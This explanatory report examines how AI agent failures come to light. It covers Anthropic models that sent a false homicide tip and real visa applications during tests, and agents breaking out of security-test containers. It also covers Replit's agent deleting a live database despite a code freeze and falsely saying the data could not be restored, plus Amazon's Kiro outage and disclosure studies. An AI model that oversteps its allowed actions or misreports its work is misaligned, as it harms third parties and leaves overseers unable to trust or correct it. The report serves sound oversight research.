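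One of the forms was a tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent through a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 pm on 18 July. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

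The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why. Anthropic found the case on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. In July, it had begun notifying the victims of the break-ins within three days of identifying them. After Anthropic's call, the police searched their records and found the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a statement, the department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

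In another test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in total, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and the other 19 in August. The department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them, and it said its systems had not been compromised.

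The 19 August applications came after Anthropic had published the July incidents, and it was adding new monitoring that month. Much of that work concerned security tests and risky training environments, and a model filling in forms on public websites would have looked harmless by comparison.

### Why the recipients could not tell

Neither recipient had a realistic way of knowing that an AI model had written to it. The model left the name and contact fields blank on the Philadelphia tip, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), so detectives could not have written back with questions. A frightened witness might also leave those fields blank, and police tip lines have to allow for that. A vague memory of somebody near a certain street could come from a real witness, a confused one or a hoaxer. If the tip had not gone to spam,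 detectives could have spent hours on it and then filed it as a lead that went nowhere.

An incomplete visa application looks as if the applicant made a mistake or gave up. The State Department receives millions of applications a year, so the single application in May would hardly have stood out. Officials might have connected the 19 applications from August if those came from the same network address or repeated the same details. Even then, officials would more readily have suspected fraud or a faulty script than an AI company's test.

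The police and the State Department had both kept the evidence, but only Anthropic's transcripts could link it to an AI. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts or never searched them, the tip would have remained in the police records as spam and the applications in the State Department's system as unfinished paperwork. Nobody would have had a reason to look at them again. A journalist could have obtained every document that either agency held without learning that an AI was involved.

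Anthropic's judgement that little harm resulted seems fair for these two cases, but the outcomes were partly luck and did not depend on anything Anthropic had done to limit the damage. A spam label kept the tip from detectives, and the visa applications were incomplete and still waiting when Anthropic found them.

For the other cases, the public has to rely on Anthropic's judgement. The company withheld the organisations' names and gave less detail than usual, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police identified themselves in a statement, which CBS News covered in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) on the day Anthropic's report came out. Reporters could then question the police and establish what had happened to the tip, which they cannot do for organisations that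 remain unnamed.

### Casar's question about internal use

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the July incidents, and the company replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Most notably, he said, Anthropic had not addressed a question about internal use. He had asked how many times in the past year a model Anthropic ran internally had acted outside its authorised container, the computing environment it was supposed to stay in. He had also asked whether Anthropic had told the government, the people affected or the public about any such events.

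Anthropic could not have answered him with the July review, because it covered evaluation runs. A rate of one break-in per 23,501 security tests is very weak evidence about the agents that Anthropic's employees use for everyday work. Those agents have different tasks and safeguards, and outsiders do not know how many sessions they run.

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth. Drawing on OpenAI's admission that its staff had seen warning signs in May, Casar asked whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. Anthropic had said in its July report that neither company knew about the open connection. This only partly answers his question, because somebody could have seen strange traffic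 without understanding what it meant.

Casar argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The record up to July supports him. Anthropic's routine checks had missed break-ins from January and April, and another company's announcement prompted the search that found the first three incidents. Anthropic has since added live monitoring to its security tests and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents. It found the January case, the police tip and the visa applications itself, but some of them months late.

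Casar set a deadline of 15 September for full answers. No direct reply to the second letter appears to be public. The September assessment met some of his demands. It gave the results of the follow-up experiments and came with the transcript of the Mythos 5 case. The October report covered internal use as well as testing, but it gave examples grouped by type of behaviour rather than the count he had requested.

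A bare count would be hard to interpret because it would depend on whether Anthropic included trivial cases, such as an agent using a link shortener to get round a limit on one of its tools, and it would rise as monitoring improved. A count by severity, published with the number of internal sessions and the share that Anthropic had monitored, would avoid most of these problems. The company's wider monitoring should make such figures easier to produce than they were in July.

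Outsiders have had few chances to check for themselves. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a report Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

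METR's investigation of the four break-ins should go much further. Under an agreement Anthropic announced on 9 September, METR gets at least eight weeks, compared with the six days its investigators spent at OpenAI. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

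It is uncertain how much of the break-in transcripts the public will see. METR also had extensive access for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The break-in transcripts probably contain fewer commercial secrets, but they include details about the victims' systems, and Anthropic has already cited protecting the victims as its reason for not releasing more of them.

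## Failures of AI agents inside the companies that use them

Most companies that run AI agents did not build the models behind them. They use agents to write software, answer questions from staff or process orders, and an agent's mistakes usually harm the company itself. The public tends to learn about them only if a customer complains loudly or an employee talks to a reporter.

### A deleted database and a 13-hour outage

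In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes programs from customers' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

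Lemkin complained on X on 18 July. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit also began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

Replit did not dispute the main facts, but accounts differ on who recovered the data. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes a Fast Company article that described the episode as "not a catastrophic software failure" and credited Replit with the recovery. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1152, and its title mentions "Loss of Production Data" but not the recovery.

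Lemkin was well known in the software business, which probably helped make the incident public. A less prominent customer could have sent the same complaint to Replit's support desk and accepted a refund, leaving no public record.

The public learned of an outage at Amazon through a leak. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it. Four unnamed people later described the events to the Financial Times, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used.

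Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error", a role with misconfigured access, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower statement, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". A failure in an internal system would be consistent with both statements.

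Amazon's explanation covers how Kiro was able to delete the system but not why it did, and an engineer with the same access might never have chosen to. Under the AI Incident Database's but-for test, whether the deletion counts as an AI incident depends largely on what the engineer would have done without Kiro, and the best evidence on that is in the report that Amazon kept private. Amazon has a stronger case for its remedy. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which should help against mistakes by both agents and humans.

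Amazon says it reviews operational incidents internally whether or not they affect customers, so somebody had already noticed the outage, established a cause and written it down. That took it past the first three filters. It passed the disclosure filter only because four people talked about it.

Journalists also uncovered the March 2026 case at Meta, in which an internal agent's advice exposed data to employees. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta classed it as a "Sev 1" security event, according to the OECD monitor's entry. The Information broke the story, and the AI Incident Database entry relies on a single follow-up article in The Verge. Without this reporting, a failure that Meta treated as serious would have left no public record.

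### Why most of these failures stay private

Suppose a furniture maker's AI purchasing agent orders 4,000 table legs twice. A manager notices after both batches arrive, and the company sends one back and pays for the transport. Someone in IT narrows the agent's permissions and closes the ticket as "duplicate order, access corrected". The company bears the whole loss, so no customer has reason to complain. The ticket doesn't mention AI, so even a later search of the company's own files for AI failures might not find it.

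Reporters are more likely to hear about spectacular losses. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says the public sees mainly the most dramatic failures, partly because companies worry about their reputations. Its examples are the Replit deletion and the case of a director of alignment at Meta who posted on X about watching her own agent delete her emails. No public database collects the subtler failures that companies find for themselves.

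Contracts also limit what companies disclose about these failures. Business software agreements usually contain confidentiality clauses, so the supplier cannot freely describe a customer's systems, and the customer may not be able to publish what it learned about the supplier's product. Lemkin could post what he liked because he was running his own experiment, but an engineer at a bank would normally have to ask the legal department first.

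Reporting agent failures also carries security risks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on the views of 23 academic and industry experts about reporting security incidents that involve agents. They warned that reports could leak confidential information and that attackers could target the reporting process itself. An account of what an agent could reach and whose authority it was using would help other companies, but it could also help an intruder.

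Companies that want to report an AI agent's failure have little guidance on how to do so. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies the lack of robust monitoring procedures and reporting templates as the central challenges. AI laws also seldom require a report. The United States had no general duty to report AI incidents up to 2026, and the European Union's AI Act focuses on serious incidents involving high-risk systems. If an agent exposes personal data, privacy or cybersecurity law may require a notice, but that notice would describe a data breach and might not mention the agent.

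### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a catalogue of failures and attacks involving agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it that supports the claim.

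Each record was then coded for the part the AI had played. In 380 records an agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target of an attack or exposure, and in 36 a person acted on its output. The other two involved only coaxing a response out of a model. The main analysis covers 336 "primary" records, in which an agent acted and the system was generative AI, the kind that produces text or code. This excludes self-driving cars, among other things.

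A separate label shows whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. The Replit deletion counts as real harm, but a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data does not, because nobody documented harm to a customer. Of the 336 primary records, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

About one in four of the primary records involved real harm, but this doesn't show how often agent failures do damage, because the share varies greatly with how the events came to light. Of the 336 primary records, 94 describe attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, or "safety failures", in which an agent went wrong with no attacker present. Real harm occurred in 78 of those 94. The other 242 are vulnerabilities that somebody disclosed responsibly or demonstrations by researchers. Only three of those involved real harm, which is unsurprising, since a researcher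 who reports a flaw is normally trying to get it fixed before anyone is hurt.

The 24% share of records involving real harm depends heavily on what researchers publish. One security research site, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

The same problem affects what looks like the registry's most alarming result, that real harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference may not mean that giving agents more freedom makes them far more dangerous. The table uses the authors' counts for the primary records. Its third column shows how many describe attacks in the wild or safety failures rather than researchers' findings.

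| How independently the agent acted | Records | Attacks in the wild and safety failures | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needed approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns rise together. Most records about assistants come from researchers probing for weaknesses, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous agents describe attacks and failures outside research. In a separate calculation on the full catalogue, the authors gave every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure types. The share of records with real harm then ranged from 34% to 45%, with no steady rise as autonomy increased. Autonomy may still matter, but these records are not enough to tell, because some groups contain only one or two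 cases and nobody knows how many agents of each kind were in use.

Ordinary workplace failures count as safety failures. The primary records include 38 of them from nearly five years, 34 of which involved real harm. The true number is probably much higher. The high share with harm suggests that mistakes caught in time rarely reach the registry, as one would expect if companies deal with them quietly.

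Having too few records of this kind can also distort safety testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. An agent could pass every test, and its developer still wouldn't know whether it will delete a database during routine work.

For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not establish how any safeguards performed. Its records come from searches in English. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check does not measure whether two people working separately would have agreed.

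The registry also has a disclosed conflict of interest. The researchers who compiled it work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents and stands to gain if customers think agents are dangerous. They have not used the registry to argue that agents are dangerous, and their main finding weakens the most frightening interpretation of the data. But an outsider would find it harder to spot bias in which events they chose to include. They plan a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it was not running when they froze the data in September.

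### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies must file annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and notices of certain important events (Form 8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. These filings are public, and companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in them. In principle, a filing could reveal an agent failure that no journalist had heard of.

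The obstacle is materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For a possible event, such as a fine, the company weighs the probability against the size. Suppose an agent at a retailer with $10 billion in annual profit misprices goods for a weekend. The retailer loses $3 million and faces a 10% chance of a $40 million penalty, which adds an expected $4 million. The total of $7 million is 0.07% of its annual profit, and few investors would care. The error may matter a great deal to the customers who paid the wrong price, but materiality depends on its importance to investors.

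A $7 million loss could destroy a small firm, and its investors would want to know about it. But small firms are often privately owned and file nothing with the SEC.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often known AI incidents appear in these filings. They searched the 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 for those involving an American listed company, which left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's three types of filing over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

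| Most specific disclosure found within 12 months | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language matched either the technology or the type of harm, but not both.

Incidents that did reach the filings tended to have cost a lot of money or ended up in formal proceedings. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. Zillow, the property website, reported about $304 million in charges, a loss too big to leave out, when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Its software was not an agent of the modern kind, but the case is especially relevant here because the company bore the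 loss from its own use of an algorithm.

The figure of 4 in 307 is fairly robust for this sample. Chincholikar and Chawla fixed their main analysis in advance, and when they read every relevant filing for 40 incidents they had classed as undisclosed, they found nothing they had missed. The line between the top two categories is less certain because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal-consequence cases, so they treat seven as the upper limit for any meaningful disclosure. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the incidents. The study did not cover earnings calls, company websites or press releases outside the filings, and Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure is not evidence that a company broke the law.

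For workplace failures, a bigger limitation is that all 307 incidents had already been in the news, so the study cannot show how often companies disclose failures that nobody else has reported. There is little reason to expect a higher rate for those failures, since most would produce neither a large charge nor a lawsuit.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk involved in an incident, an easier standard to meet than mentioning the incident itself. The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Claude models labelled both sets using 24 risk types, and a human coder who checked samples largely agreed with the labels. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings both before and after the event.

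In half of these incidents (950), the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In another 845, it disclosed the risk type both times. In only 99 incidents, the company disclosed the risk type for the first time afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%, which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure. The two studies share some incidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent.

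Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctions, makes errors or comes under attack, but for 2% of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Agent failures inside companies would mostly count as system failures, but a general warning was enough to count as disclosure. A Microsoft filing that warned "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering the Bing chatbot's tendency to make things up in long conversations. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

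Companies that only deploy AI had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that provide it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. This matters for workplace agents because most companies that use them are deployers.

Company size probably matters too. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. The paper's explanation is that a single incident is too small to be material at a company that large, especially if AI is not its main business. Amazon's outage would fit this explanation well, since the failure of a cost-reporting tool in one region for 13 hours would hardly affect the accounts of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

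The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies appear to have been responding more to general excitement about AI than to their own incidents. Of the 972 occasions in the study when a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, the first annual-report season after ChatGPT had been on the market for a full year.

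Coverage is probably lower than half, because the study counted even a vague sentence as a match. The study also leaves out most of the incidents it collected, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which is privately owned, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Like Chincholikar and Chawla's work, the study started from public databases, so it could not include failures that a company had kept to itself.

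*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC issue guidance on which AI incidents are material, modelled on its 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. The paper's examples include systematic model failures and major service outages. Such guidance would make it harder for a listed company to present a serious failure as a routine fault. It would not apply to private companies and probably would not cover Amazon's outage. The SEC has so far declined to write disclosure rules specifically for AI, according to Allmendinger and colleagues.

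### Small developers and open models

Rules written for AI developers could fill part of the gap, but many apply only to the largest developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's RAISE Act for this. The act covers "frontier" models, which it defines by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that these measures indicate little about the risk from an agent, and that the criteria should be how independently it acts, where it is used and which tools it can operate.

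Replit's agent was able to do damage because it could write to a live database, and Amazon itself attributed the Kiro outage to excessive access. A cheaper, less capable model with the same permissions could have made the same mistakes, perhaps more often.

Matias and Zhang's second argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. When a company uses a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives the requests and may notice when an agent goes wrong. When a company runs a downloaded model, the developer can't see how it is used. Suppose a six-person firm builds a bookkeeping agent on such a model and sells it to 300 shops. If the agent enters the wrong tax rate for a month, the shops and the firm may find out, but the model's developer will not, so a law that requires the developer to report failures will produce no report.

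Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many designed for finance and business operations. They also cite University of Toronto research, published in June, showing that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to another. Severe harm therefore need not involve one of the largest developers.

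There are still good reasons to regulate those large developers first. They are few and easy to identify, they can afford compliance staff, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere came from their models. A threshold based on computing power is also simpler to check than one based on how a customer uses an agent. But the resulting reports would not be representative of agent failures in general.

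Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the one that deploys it. They recognise that this needs common standards and an easy way to file reports, and they say the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. A duty on deployers would also need to define which failures count, or officials would receive thousands of notices about duplicate orders. Even a good definition would work only if companies recorded an agent's part in a failure when it happened. The furniture maker, for example, filed its mistake as an access problem, so it would not know it had anything to report.

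## People judged by software they cannot see

People who apply for a job or a state benefit don't have the files that a company can search after its agent fails. In their study of the AI Incident Database, Richards and colleagues put job applicants in a category for people who have to deal with AI while trying to do something else. Many of them never find out that AI was involved.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an unusually well-documented example. Tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The public learned only years later that software had helped choose whom the officials investigated.

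### How the Dutch software chose parents

The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and settles the difference later, so families can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authorities, which enforce the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

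The model compared each new application with past ones that the authorities had classed as correct or incorrect. It assigned points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning that it could change how it worked without a programmer's involvement. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They suspended payments to the highest-scoring applicants and passed their files to an official, who received no information about why the score was high.

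Officials and the rules they worked under determined what happened next. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the parent automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and could not repay in instalments. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their new detection methods, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases.

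Nobody knows exactly how many families they wrongly pursued. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. These figures cover the whole scandal, so they probably include parents the model never selected.

### Seven years to establish one risk factor

Parents knew something was wrong as soon as the authorities stopped their payments or demanded money back, but when they asked what they had done, they often got no answer. Amnesty International lists citizens, whistleblowers, lawyers, politicians, journalists and the National Ombudsman among those who raised the alarm. The Ombudsman published a report in August 2017 on the harsh treatment of 232 families, and the scandal reached the wider public in 2018.

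The software's role in the scandal became public later. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authorities' use of a self-learning algorithm was revealed in 2019. In July 2020, seven years after the model came into use, the Data Protection Authority established that nationality had played a role in it.

People detected this harm early but struggled to attribute it to software. Like the police who received Claude's false tip, the parents had only their own half of the evidence. Their letters from the tax office didn't show whether software or an official had picked their files. The official couldn't have explained the software's score either. The regulator learned more because it examined how the tax authorities processed applicants' data.

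### When it happened and what the software caused

The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the scandal, *Incident 101*. The harm has no clear start or end, so anyone dating it has to choose a year, and that choice affects yearly counts. The government began harsher, more automated enforcement in 2011 and started using the model in 2013, and the public found out in 2018. Paeth and colleagues cite the entry under 2018, so a chart using that date would place the case five years after the model came into use.

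Giving each of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by June 2021 a separate entry would take about 26 times as many entries as the whole database had reached by July 2026. Paeth and colleagues describe a compromise called an "incident variant", for events with the same causes, the same AI system and similar harms. But it would suit only the families the software had selected, and outsiders can't tell which families those are.

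Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, an article about the dangers of algorithms, opens with Chermaine Leysner, who was studying social work and had three children under six. In 2012 she received a letter demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The article reports that the bill was over €100,000 and the ordeal lasted nine years. The letter came a year before the authorities adopted the model, so the model cannot have triggered it. Leysner was a victim of the scandal, but her case may not have been an AI incident.

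Officials also used nationality without the model's help. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Without the model, officials would presumably have checked other files, and the same rules would have ruined some of those families. The software probably had more influence on who suffered than on how much they suffered. The case of a parent whom it selected for lacking Dutch citizenship would pass the database's but-for test, but the scandal as a whole might not.

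The database entry attributes the false accusations partly to an algorithm that treated a second nationality as a risk factor. But Amnesty International describes the algorithm as checking whether someone had Dutch citizenship, which would not have singled out someone with both Dutch and Moroccan passports. The cabinet later admitted that parents with dual citizenship were also more likely to be investigated. Officials' manual searches could explain this, since the Data Protection Authority could not rule out that they had retrieved second nationalities. If so, the entry wrongly attributes the officials' selection of dual citizens to the algorithm.

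### A hiring case with 15,000 plaintiffs

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and every one rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), and the plaintiffs argue that this raises doubts about whether a person reviewed the applications. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers make the decisions.

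The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described this as clearing a "low bar". The group includes only applicants whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. One Workday feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

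The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported that the judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims against Workday. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

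Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, including its claim that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Applicants could hardly have supplied that evidence, because the rating goes to the employer. But Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's rating.

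Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most applications fail either way. It is better evidence of how little applicants can see, since they had no way to tell which employers had turned the features on.

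### How little one rejection reveals

According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so rejection is the normal result.

Suppose a fair screening program would select 10% of applicants from every group, while a biased one selects 10% of one group and 8% of an equally qualified second group. Someone in the second group has a 92% chance of rejection if the program is biased and a 90% chance if it is fair. If this person initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the program is biased, one rejection should raise that to only 50.5% (0.92 / (0.92 + 0.90)).

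A long run of rejections is more informative. At the average rate on Workday, and treating each application as independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is about 1 in 2,700. An applicant with that record has good reason to think something is wrong, but can't tell from their own history whether the cause is bias, a crowded field, a weak CV or a habit of applying for unsuitable jobs.

To do that, somebody has to compare groups. The number of applicants needed in each group is approximately:

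n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which limits false alarms to one in 20 when there is no real difference. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 10% and 8%, n is about 3,200.

| Applicants in each group | Expected selections | Chance of detecting the gap |
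|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 and 8 | 8% |
| 500 | 50 and 40 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 100 and 80 | 35% |
| 3,200 | 320 and 256 | 80% |

A smaller gap needs far more data. With rates of 10% and 9%, the number rises to about 13,500 per group.

A large employer or its software supplier can have records on this scale, but the records may lack important details. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and their expert did not analyse age. The court had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could often serve as a substitute for ages.

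Finding the gap still would not show which applicants were harmed. The program would reject 2,944 of the 3,200 people in the disadvantaged group, including 64 whom a fair program would have let through. The chance that bias changed the outcome for any one rejected applicant is therefore about 2%. An editor asking whether AI caused a particular rejection would nearly always have to answer "probably not", even though the program had harmed 64 people.

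The court avoided this problem by requiring applicants who want an order to stop the practice to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to prove that they would have got the job, although those who want damages may have to show more.

### Notice and explanation

The simplest remedy is to tell people that software was used in a decision about them. If the Dutch authorities had done so, parents could have mentioned the software in their complaints, and journalists could have asked about it years earlier. But everyone would get the same notice, so it would not show whether the software treats groups differently. A general warning that an employer "may use AI" would not even show whether the employer had used it. Amnesty International recommends a public register with detailed information about the algorithms that government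 bodies use, which outsiders could at least use to start investigating.

A right to an explanation goes further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Amnesty International interpreted this right in 2021 as applying only where no human had a real part in the decision. Under that reading, the Dutch case had an absurd result, because parents were entitled to an explanation if the system had approved their applications but not if their files had gone to an official. The EU's highest court took a broader view in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

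Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which is separate from the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, also covers many decisions in which a human takes part. Someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and public benefits. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. If those rules are postponed, it is doubtful whether applicants can rely on Article 86 before they take effect.

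This right would be most useful when the software explicitly uses a factor that it shouldn't. One accurate explanation that listed Dutch citizenship could have exposed the problem long before 2020. The right would be much less useful against a hiring program that never asks about age but gives older people lower ratings because of how they describe their skills. An applicant might receive an accurate explanation that cites a poor skills match but doesn't mention anyone else's rating. People also have to ask for an explanation, and most will do so only if they already suspect something.

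### Audits and access to data

A bias audit can compare a hiring tool's results across groups of applicants, which an individual applicant can't do. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. They do not have to cover age or disability, so an employer could comply without testing for the age discrimination alleged against Workday.

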